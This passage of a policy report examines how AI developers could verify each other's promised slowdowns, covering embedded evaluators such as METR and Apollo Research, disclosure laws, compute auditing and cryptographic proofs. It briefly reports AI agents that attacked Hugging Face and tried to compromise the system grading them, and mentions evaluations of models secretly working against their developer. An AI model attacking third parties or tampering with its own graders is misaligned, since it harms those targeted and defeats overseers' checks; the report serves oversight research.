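Amodei's model is bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison mainly shows what AI evaluators lack. They enter by invitation and have no power to order anything, while bank examiners work for a public agency that can demand records and order a bank to change its practices. A bank also can't replace an examiner it dislikes. Supervisors review several banks on the same subject and compare the results, which is close to what mutual disclosure requires.

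### What Anthropic has granted

On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic itself pays for the work, although it says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

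Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial ties to the laboratories they assess. Accenture might do careful work anyway, but a rival would have reason to discount its report that Anthropic had slowed.

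METR is a more convincing choice, and its access goes further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

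Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. The top tier, which so far contains only METR, adds employee-like access. In the upper two tiers, Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but evaluators may dispute these in public as long as they don't reveal the redacted material.

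METR could probably check much of Anthropic's delay on these terms. Anthropic says some information, including on compute and training, is too commercially sensitive to publish, and offers evaluators deep access instead. An evaluator can examine chip logs without knowing a model's architecture, but would find it harder to judge why the model had become more efficient. However, the published remit covers risks, incidents and practices, so METR would need a further agreement to certify the company's pace regularly.

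Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, contrasts them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks and expects much material to go unreviewed. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had so much to read that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. An evaluator that has to account for every large computing job at a developer would have far more to review.

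### What OpenAI has granted

Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
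| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no published results on internal-only models |

The assessors can receive unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on the task. This is much more than outside testers usually get, but less than Altman promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

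Contact with employees is limited too. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone OpenAI has not pre-approved, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

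Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is the main task in Amodei's plan. He also quotes Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed. Balesni saw auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised much more. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support its objection.

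The terms are poorly suited to mutual disclosure. METR may learn the size and dates of the largest reinforcement learning run, but its task is to look for misbehaviour in that run. Transluce can't publish anything about internal-only models, the ones that would show whether OpenAI had slowed. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it, such as the existence of a secret training run, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

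### May an evaluator tell one developer what it saw at another?

Evaluators can now generally share with a developer's rivals only what they are allowed to make public. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation in The Indian Express, reports that some contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR's newer terms with Anthropic let it publish its findings, but they do not give it a way to share information privately with OpenAI.

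Developers are trying to reduce the chance that evaluators will pass information between laboratories. Reuters reports that they fear losing trade secrets to competitors this way, and that the measures under discussion include having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cool-off periods.

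These precautions need not prevent mutual disclosure if they apply to individuals rather than the whole organisation. METR could keep one team at Anthropic and another at OpenAI, both using the same method. A small office outside both companies could then receive a single conclusion from each team, such as "within the limit" or "over the limit", and pass it to the other developer. Both contracts would have to allow this explicitly, as Alaga and Schuett's auditor needs permission in advance to report a failed test.

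The contracts would also have to say how soon the evaluator may report. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants assessors to give a developer time to fix problems before they publish. That delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it adds to the time it takes to detect a breach of an agreed limit.

Evaluators who report a breach also risk losing access to the company. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access involves a trade-off. METR and Redwood Research stood by the findings of their Hugging Face report, but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in had affected their judgement calls when writing and redacting it. A mutual auditor would face more of this pressure because it would report bad news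 directly to the company's competitors. Funding evaluators from a common pool would help, as would barring developers from dismissing their evaluators while the agreement lasts.

### What developers already tell one another

The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to voluntarily share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that very few details of how this works are public. A warning about a worrying capability could resemble the notice in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, but the Forum has not announced any duty for the recipients to pause.

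Three members are also cooperating on a more pressing problem. *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese 'distillation'* (Semafor, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are sharing information to detect adversarial distillation, in which an outsider trains a model on the outputs of theirs. They are mainly worried about Chinese developers. This shows that fierce competitors can set up an exchange when each gains from it. But the information they share is about attacks by outsiders, so it does not reveal how fast any of the three is advancing.

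In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's models. VentureBeat reported that the tests put models in difficult simulated situations, and that Anthropic said laboratories gain from comparing notes because no single team can explore every useful scenario. Reasoning models generally resisted prompts meant to bypass their safeguards. But all the tested models had already been released, so neither company learned anything about the other's current training.

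Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which the proposal that laboratories inspect one another was among the least popular, though it still scored 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents from the laboratories rated it higher than academics did (1.2 against 0.3), but the difference was not statistically significant.

Talks on a new industry standards body could produce a more regular channel for disclosure. Business Today reports that three companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have discussed one, and that Altman told employees it should not depend on the US government to take the lead. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the company's support for work on common standards through the Appia Foundation. Shared definitions would make developers' figures comparable, but a standards body would still need the right to collect those figures and tell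 members what they showed.

### What developers must report to governments

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to disclose the relevant facts. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or after the developer learns that it will. The illustrative cluster of 100,000 chips would pass this threshold in about three days, so the Commission could learn of a large run near its start. The Commission can also request technical documentation that includes training compute and time. Felstead notes that the Act also requires developers to evaluate the riskiest models and report on them.

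The Commission must not disclose confidential business information, but it publishes a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risk. A rival could learn from the list that a model exists, but not whether its developer started training it later than planned. The Act applies to models that companies place on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

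California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the earliest of the American state measures on frontier AI, which also include New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Large developers in California must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. They must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, and the office publishes only anonymised summaries of incidents. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety plans, and it requires them to report incidents within 72 hours.

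A company can also satisfy such laws without revealing how it really makes decisions. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own separate policy.

Washington has so far relied on voluntary measures. OpenAI says the administration is working on a framework for government tests of the most capable models' cyber abilities. In late September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with four safety measures. One is independent evaluation, but the accord does not specify how it should work. President Trump has called the accord "morally binding". It has had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. Meta's signature is also useful, because it commits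 the main opponent of coordinated slowing to some form of outside review.

| Arrangement | What developers report | Who receives it | What a rival learns about pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | Other members | Nothing, as far as the public terms show |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal evidence within an agreed scope | The evaluator, then the public after redactions | Occasional published findings |
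| EU AI Act | Models above 10^25 FLOP, and training details on request | European Commission | Which models are on the public list |
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, incidents and risk summaries | The public and a state office | No regular measure of pace |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety plans and incidents | The public and the state | No regular measure of pace |
| White House Accord | Independent reviews, by no specified method | Not specified | Nothing |

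No developer regularly learns from these arrangements whether another has slowed. METR's October assessment of Anthropic's acceleration came closest. Every competitor could read it without having to provide a comparable figure in return.

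## How could a disclosure be checked?

An evaluator with full access to a developer's records would still have to decide whether to believe them. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm both that the computing a developer declared happened as described and that the developer did no other large-scale computing. A developer that wanted to cheat would exploit the weaker check. If inspectors would catch a false record 95% of the time but an unreported cluster only 20% of the time, the developer's chance of getting caught is about 20%.

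The search for undeclared work matters especially for slowing, because a developer that says it slowed is claiming that it did not do certain work. Logs can show only that Anthropic's recorded chips were busy with other work in December. To confirm that the company did no pretraining that month, inspectors must also establish that it had no other chips.

### Confirming the declared work

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check training runs without showing inspectors the developer's trade secrets. The proposal adapts proof-of-learning, an earlier technique for proving who trained a model. Applied to a frontier developer, it would work roughly like this:

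1. Inspectors get a list of the developer's chips, pick some at random and check their serial numbers.
2. At random moments, software built into each chip saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training.
3. For every training run, the developer keeps a log of the settings, the data in order, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at regular intervals.
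4. The developer gives inspectors a hash of the log, a short code that will no longer match if anyone changes the log.
5. Only then do the inspectors choose which segments of the run to test. A segment is the training between two checkpoints.
6. On a computing cluster that both sides trust, they load the first checkpoint, repeat the training on the same data and compare the result with the second checkpoint.

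Chips introduce tiny random differences, so the results never match exactly and inspectors have to allow a small margin. The fingerprints tie the log to real chips. Shavit thinks it would probably be very hard to invent a different run that ended in the same weights.

Researchers have since turned the re-running step into more detailed protocols. *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking scientists' training runs, draws checkpoints at intervals during the run, so the trainer can delete those not picked. *OVIG* (2026) is for customers who pay someone else to train a model. A committee repeats random parts of the training, and the provider is paid only if every part passes. The customer publishes the starting model, data and settings beforehand, which a frontier developer would be unlikely to do.

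Reinforcement learning is harder to check than pretraining. A developer can hand over a hash of its pretraining data before the run starts, which makes a false log much harder to construct. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data as it learns, so the developer can't hash that data in advance. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design that might help, because it covers the text that models produce. A device records hashes of the data leaving a cluster. For each hash that inspectors pick, the developer sends the matching prompts and outputs to a separate facility, which tries to reproduce the same data. If enough samples match, the cluster had little time left for hidden work.

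None of this is secure yet against a determined cheat. Researchers have fooled early versions of proof-of-learning, and Shavit's inspectors face a harder problem, since the developer knows the true history of the run and may spend a lot to disguise it. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed detecting deceptive code and data as an open problem. Inspectors can make cheating harder by keeping some of their tests secret until the developer has committed to its log.

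### How many segments would inspectors need to re-run?

Suppose 2% of the segments in a log are false. A single random check has a 98% chance of missing them, so for n checks:

chance of finding at least one false segment = 1 − 0.98^n

If 2% of the segments in a training run are misreported, checking 50 segments at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one of them, and checking 150 has a 95% chance. For a long run, these figures hardly depend on the total number of segments.

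The amount of computation needed for the checks does depend on the number of segments. In the earlier example of a 90-day run on 100,000 chips, if the log has 10,000 segments, each covers about 13 minutes, and 150 of them make up 1.5% of the run. A trusted cluster of 1,000 equally fast chips would need 135 days to repeat them, which is too slow to check compliance with a six-week delay. If the log has 100,000 segments, repeating 150 of them takes less than two weeks. But the developer then has to save ten times as many checkpoints, each of which may take up terabytes, unless it can delete most of them during the run, as in *SciCheck*.

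Sampling is much worse at finding small falsehoods. If only 0.1% of the segments are false, 150 checks have a 14% chance of finding one. In this example, 0.1% of the run is about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-3.

### Finding work that nobody declared

The search for undeclared work starts with chip sales. Fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023, according to Shavit, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to their owners. Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose that sellers check who their customers are, much as banks do. Older chips are a bigger problem. Scher and Thiergart note that millions were already in use by 2024 and that, as far as they knew, nobody had tracked them centrally.

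Inspectors also have to look for hidden work on chips they know about. Shavit calculated how many chips they would need to examine for a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. These are the results for an owner with 100,000 chips, each of which saves a fingerprint about every ten days:

| Size of the hidden run | Chips to inspect each year |
|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 24,300 |
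| 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 2,980 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 771 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 |

A large training run uses so many chips that a small sample will probably include one of them. Shavit estimated that catching a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take about 232 inspectors, each examining 1,000 chips per year. This estimate assumes ten million chips worldwide, and the number of inspections grows in proportion to the number of chips. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

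Satellites can spot the construction of data centres and power plants, and infrared images can show that a data centre is in use, because a working one stays at about the same temperature all day. Unusually heavy demand on the power grid is another clue. But AI data centres look much like the tens of thousands of other data centres, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips. They think searching for data centres could work if the only sites that mattered were those with more than about 50,000 AI chips.

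For American companies, cloud providers' records are probably more useful than satellite images. The records show how much computing each customer rented and when, and the customer doesn't write them. However, Google both rents chips to Anthropic and competes with it, so an independent evaluator should compare Google's records with Anthropic's logs.

Employees may know about work that appears in none of these records. Suppose each person who knows of a breach has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 92% if 50 people know, but only 40% if 10 do. Baker and colleagues also say that the value of whistleblowers depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices.

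Rewards and legal protection could make people more willing to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Developers that agreed to slow could at least allow their staff to share confidential information with an evaluator. The evaluator could also interview people from several teams separately and look for inconsistencies in their accounts.

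### Why research ideas are harder to check

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking that nobody is doing forbidden research. Eight target secret projects, twelve apply to organisations known to do advanced AI work, and five monitor the use of known chips. The other three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from being developed or spreading. Some mechanisms are familiar, such as search warrants and auditors who work full-time inside a company. Others are more intrusive, such as lie detectors, sting operations and software that monitors researchers' computer use.

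Even with all of these, small experiments would be very hard to find. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. The cluster of 100,000 chips could do that much computation in 25 seconds. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips this small.

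A new idea becomes easier to detect when its inventor tries to use it. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer has to test them with more compute before relying on them. Scher therefore suggests that inspectors review the training code run on monitored clusters and look for unfamiliar methods. In a slowdown, new methods might be legal, but an evaluator could still compare the code for Anthropic's January run with the plan for its November run to see what its researchers had learned in between.

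The number of people who can advance the frontier is also small, probably thousands or tens of thousands, so interviews could reach a good share of them. Interviews will matter less as AI agents take over research, because a project that needs only chips and a few people to supervise the agents has few potential whistleblowers. But companies can monitor AI agents much more closely than human employees, with fewer legal and ethical objections.

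### Which tools are ready?

Scher and Thiergart rated how feasible each tool was and estimated how long it would take to design and introduce. A feasibility rating of "high" means they saw no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means some invention was still necessary.

| Tool | Rating and time | For companies under one government | Between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | High, under 1 year | National law | Shared register and monitoring of chip factories |
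| Counting chips in data centres | High, under 1 year | Contract or regulator | Treaty right of entry |
| Satellite images | High, under 1 year | Rarely necessary | Each country can use its own |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | High, under 1 year | Contract, backed by legal protection | Asylum and interviews on neutral ground |
| Re-running parts of a training run | Medium, 1–5 years | Evaluator's secure cluster | Cluster that rival states both trust |
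| Tamper-proof monitoring devices beside chips | Medium, 2–5 years | Probably unnecessary at first | Important, since states may tamper with chips |

The ratings assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have little confidence in most of the estimates. But later work broadly supports their view of which tools are closest to ready. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblowers and interviews could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined cheater could probably evade the technical tools until they improve. In June 2026 Scher still thought that monitoring what chips do needed significant research.

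Companies under one government could start checking disclosures sooner than rival countries could. Companies are less able than a state to tamper with hardware and more likely to employ people who would report a breach. A voluntary contract could give evaluators access to a developer's buildings, staff, logs and cloud bills. It couldn't make chip sellers or other companies hand over their records, or authorise a search of premises the developer had not declared, so those checks would need a law. If the developers were in different countries, even a routine visit to a data centre would require an agreement between their governments.

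### False alarms and the cost of checking

Suppose each honestly reported segment has a 0.1% chance of failing its test because of random hardware differences. If inspectors checked 150 segments and required every one to pass, they would wrongly accuse about 14% of honest developers. They could avoid most of these mistakes by retesting any segment that failed.

Other discrepancies would reappear in a second test. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run that requires 10^25 FLOP in theory may use 1.5 × 10^25. If the developer reports only the smaller figure, a third of the computing looks unexplained even though the developer has done nothing wrong.

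When breaches are rare, a large share of alarms will be false. Suppose five of 100 inspections are at developers that are cheating. If inspectors catch 90% of the cheats and wrongly flag 5% of the honest developers, they will raise about nine alarms, and about half will be mistaken. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors ask for an explanation first, then investigate, and only later demand more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of some chips, or partial penalties.

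Checking also costs money. Developers have to store checkpoints, pay for the re-runs and pause chips to save fingerprints. Shavit expects them to accept an extra cost of 1% of their training budget much more readily than 20%. One percent of Anthropic's compute spending on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 would be at least $59 million, and 20% would be about $1.2 billion.

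### A modest slowdown or a full halt

The more a developer could gain by cheating, the higher the chance of detection an agreement needs. If a developer would gain G from an undetected breach and lose L from a detected one, it can't expect to gain by cheating as long as the chance of detection is at least G / (G + L). Suppose L is 4. In a modest slowdown, where a breach might gain a developer only 1, a 20% chance of detection is enough. In a long halt, where a breach might gain it 8, inspectors need a 67% chance.

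A halt requires simpler evidence than a slowdown, because any frontier training run is a breach. In a slowdown, inspectors have to measure how much work a developer did, with a margin of error smaller than the agreed cut. If they can account for the developer's computing to within 5%, they can confirm a 30% cut in capability research but not a 3% cut.

Small experiments also matter more in a halt, because their results have longer to accumulate. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, unrestricted research improves it by 13% in six weeks and ninefold in two years. A short slowdown can therefore leave small experiments unrestricted, while a long halt would have to restrict them and check that everyone complied. Evaluators inside American companies could probably use logs, cloud bills and interviews to confirm a substantial cut lasting a few months. For a halt between countries, Scher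 and Thiergart want checks that would make a violation many times slower or more expensive, for instance by forcing a forbidden training run to take more than 100 times as long.

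## Can a developer prove it has slowed without revealing its secrets?

The logs, code and interviews that could confirm a slowdown would also help a rival compete. Training methods and data could help the rival build a better model, and a copy of the weights would give it the model. If it knew when a product was due, it could bring forward its own launch, and it could use figures on customer demand to decide which customers to pursue. Mowshowitz thinks that even well-meaning developers have intellectual property to hide, which is one reason evaluators have not received all the access they were promised.

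The measures discussed so far give away very different amounts. This rough ranking starts with the least revealing.

| Measure | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|
| Chip numbers and electricity use | The developer's overall size, which rivals can partly estimate already |
| AI's share of research work | How far the developer has automated its research |
| Size and start date of the next run | How large the next model may be and when it may appear |
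| Division of compute | Customer demand and research priorities |
| Scores of unreleased models | How close the race is |
| Efficiency tests | How much the developer's methods have improved |
| Job logs, training code and data | The methods themselves |
| Saved models | The weights |

An evaluator most needs the records near the bottom, because those near the top can look the same whether or not a developer has slowed.

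### Telling rivals less

Developers can protect some of this information without new technology, for example by disclosing it late. A launch date is of little use to a rival after the launch. But the delay also means that breaches take longer to detect. If rivals must discover a breach within ten months, a three-month delay uses up almost a third of that time.

Developers can also report ranges instead of exact figures, though wide ranges can hide large changes. If a developer reports its capability research only as 0–20% or 20–40% of its compute, a cut from 38% to 22% wouldn't show up, while a cut from 21% to 19% would look large. Reporting only a combined total for all the developers keeps each one's figure private, but it also hides which of them is responsible for any increase.

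A confidential review team, such as embedded evaluators, can examine the details and certify to rivals only whether the developer stayed within the limit. If the team has to repeat parts of a training run, it also needs a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

A single certificate reveals very little about a figure, but a series of them can reveal the figure itself. If rivals could choose a new limit each time, seven answers would identify one value among 128, because each answer halves the possibilities. Developers should therefore fix the limits in advance.

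All these arrangements require rivals to trust whoever handles the figures. Three cryptographic methods can reduce the need for that trust.

### Commitments

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer fix a record now and reveal it later. The developer adds a long random number to the record, computes a hash of both and publishes the hash. When it later reveals the record and the random number, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the record hasn't changed. Without the random number, a rival who knew that the record was a start date in 2027 could work out the date by hashing all 365 possibilities and seeing which one matched.

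Anthropic could have used a commitment before it postponed its pretraining run. If it had published a hash of its training plan in the summer, it could now show METR the plan, and METR would know that Anthropic had not invented the November date afterwards. But a developer could publish hashes of several plans and later reveal the most convenient one. To prevent this, an agreement would have to allow each developer only one current plan and require all the hashes to be kept in a shared list.

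Commitments take little time to compute. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports committing to all the intermediate steps of a model's computation in 5.8 milliseconds. An older system that produces full proofs took 388 seconds on Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion weights. The faster method gives a weaker guarantee, and its proofs can include some of the model's weights.

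### Secure computation

Secure multi-party computation lets several developers calculate a result from their private figures without showing those figures to one another. Suppose laboratories A, B and C used 3, 5 and 4 units of compute for capability research. Each splits its figure into three random pieces that add up to it, counting only the last two digits of any sum. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other two laboratories.

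| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Sum | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 41 | 87 | 75 | 203 | 03 |
| From B | 62 | 18 | 25 | 105 | 05 |
| From C | 90 | 33 | 81 | 204 | 04 |
| Last two digits of column total | 93 | 38 | 81 | 212 | 12 |

Each laboratory adds up the three pieces it holds and publishes the last two digits of the sum. The published results, 93, 38 and 81, add up to 212, and the last two digits give the total, 12 units. A can work out that B and C used 9 units between them, but not how much each used. A learns nothing from the 62 it received from B, because B's other two pieces could bring the sum to any figure.

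With only two laboratories, each can work out the other's figure from the total. If A used 3 units and the total is 8, B must have used 5. With three laboratories, the figures stay private only if no two laboratories cooperate. If C joins and the total is 12, A and B could pool their figures and subtract 8 from 12 to find that C used 4. The total is also a weak check on cheating, because it stays at 12 if B cuts its use by 2 units while A secretly adds 2.

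A yes-or-no result would be more useful. The laboratories could jointly calculate whether each was below a limit of 6 units and reveal only the answers. This would protect the exact figures even with two participants, because A would learn only whether B had used less than 6 units.

Adding a few numbers with secure computation takes almost no time, but running a language model with it is much harder. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) attributes much of the overhead to communication between the parties. Secure computation is therefore better suited to computing totals than to running capability tests.

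### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without showing why. For example, a developer can use one to convince a colour-blind inspector that two balls, which look identical to him, are different colours. The inspector puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, and shows them again. The developer then says whether the inspector swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the developer could only guess, with about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the inspector can be confident that the colours differ without knowing what they are.

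Developers could use more elaborate proofs to support their test scores. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, outsiders can't verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, which come from tests on its internal code. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, describe a procedure that could make such figures checkable:

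1. The developer and an auditor agree on a measure, such as perplexity.
2. The developer commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test text.
4. The developer proves what the committed model scored on that text.

The developer has to commit to the weights first, so it can't adjust the model to suit the text. But it could commit to an older, weaker model, which is the more likely way to cheat in a slowdown.

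Liang and colleagues estimate that producing a proof takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. They calculated the 131 seconds by adding up the times of separate operations on artificial data, so they have not yet shown the whole procedure on a real model. The auditor also has to know the model's architecture, which Anthropic doesn't show even to METR.

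Other researchers have produced proofs for much larger models. The table converts their results to seconds per token, although they used different hardware and proved somewhat different things.

| System | Model size (parameters) | Proving time per token | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' compiler (2025) | 7 billion | 2,646 seconds | Yes |
| zkPyTorch | 8 billion | 150 seconds | Yes |
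| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 0.26 seconds (estimate) | Yes, by design |
| Sable | 32 billion | About 0.02 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | About 0.01 seconds | Yes |

*DiFR* (2025) gives the first result and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) the second. The last two come from *Sable* (2026), which compares its own system with Anthropic's FlashProve. FlashProve could prove a result on a 1,024-token text in roughly ten seconds because the model it works on, Llama 4 Maverick, uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token.

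That is still slow compared with running the model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve's proving time per chip is about 71 to 93 times what an ordinary eight-chip system needs to read the same text. An evaluator who tests a model once a month could probably accept this. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

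Song also notes that FlashProve and similar systems prove the result for a whole-number version of the model. Real models round their calculations differently, so an honest developer may be unable to prove exactly what its model did. Song's own design instead checks random samples of the original calculation. It is meant to catch companies that secretly serve customers a cheaper model, and at its default settings a company could skip almost half the computation undetected. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would make the proofs about 6.6 times as expensive.

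All these systems prove what a finished model does. Proving how a developer trained it is much harder. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, cites an estimate that existing methods would make training about 500,000 times as costly. In June 2026 they proposed a design that would prove only randomly chosen training steps. They estimate that it would add 2–10% to the cost of training, not counting the proofs themselves, and that a usable prototype would take about 36 months.

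The design covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It doesn't yet cover training across several data centres or reinforcement learning, which a developer could use to keep improving its models.

### Valid proofs about false records

None of the three methods ensures that a record is true or complete. A commitment preserves a false log as well as an accurate one. If laboratory B enters 2 units instead of 5, the secure computation gives a total of 9 with no sign of an error. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the entries in a log add up to less than the limit even if the developer left out an entire data centre.

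Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recognise that a trainer who produces all the commitments can invent a consistent set for computation that never happened. They therefore propose that the auditor attach a device to the network cables between computers to record the traffic independently. But the device wouldn't record traffic in a cluster the auditor didn't know about, so inspections and chip tracking would still be necessary.

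Cryptography may be most useful for proving that a developer's chip use for capability research stayed below a limit. Cloud providers, or meters in the developer's own data centres, could digitally sign each reading of chip use. The developer would commit to the signed readings and prove that the relevant total was below the limit without revealing the readings. Such a proof should already be practical, because adding up a million readings takes far less computation than running a large model, which performs billions of multiplications for each token. The developer could still cheat by using chips outside the scheme or mislabelling what its chips did.

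### A store of everyone's secrets

A third-party evaluator that keeps several developers' records in one place is an obvious target for thieves and foreign intelligence services. Suppose any store of records has a 5% chance of a breach each year. If three developers each keep their own records, and breaches are independent, the chance that a thief gets all three sets in the same year is about 1 in 8,000. If the evaluator also keeps copies of all three sets in one store, that chance rises to about 5%.

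Models may also be a threat, so evaluators need to protect their private tests and results from them as well as from human attackers. In July, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to compromise the system that was grading them, according to the law firm Holland & Knight.

The simplest precaution is for evaluators to leave raw records with the developer and take away only their conclusions. If two developers' data must be processed on the same computer, special hardware can keep each from seeing the other's. Anthropic has described a system called Confidential Inference, in which only servers that can prove they are trustworthy can decrypt data. The system could also help protect model weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest using similar hardware for model evaluations, so that the computer runs only code both sides have approved. But they doubt that today's AI chips could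 withstand an attack by a capable state. Song adds that users of such hardware have to trust its manufacturer.

### What the law lets a developer pass on

Holland & Knight lists trade secrets, intellectual property and fiduciary duties, as well as competition law, among the legal risks of agreements to slow. Competition law also applies when developers exchange information through an intermediary. American law generally protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer can keep this protection if it shows a training method to an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement, but not if it publishes the method.

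A developer may also need consent from cloud providers, data suppliers and customers before it hands over bills or usage records, because its contracts with them often contain confidentiality clauses. Directors have a fiduciary duty to act in the company's interests, and shareholders might object if the directors gave away valuable secrets. A reciprocal agreement would be easier to defend because the company would get something in return.

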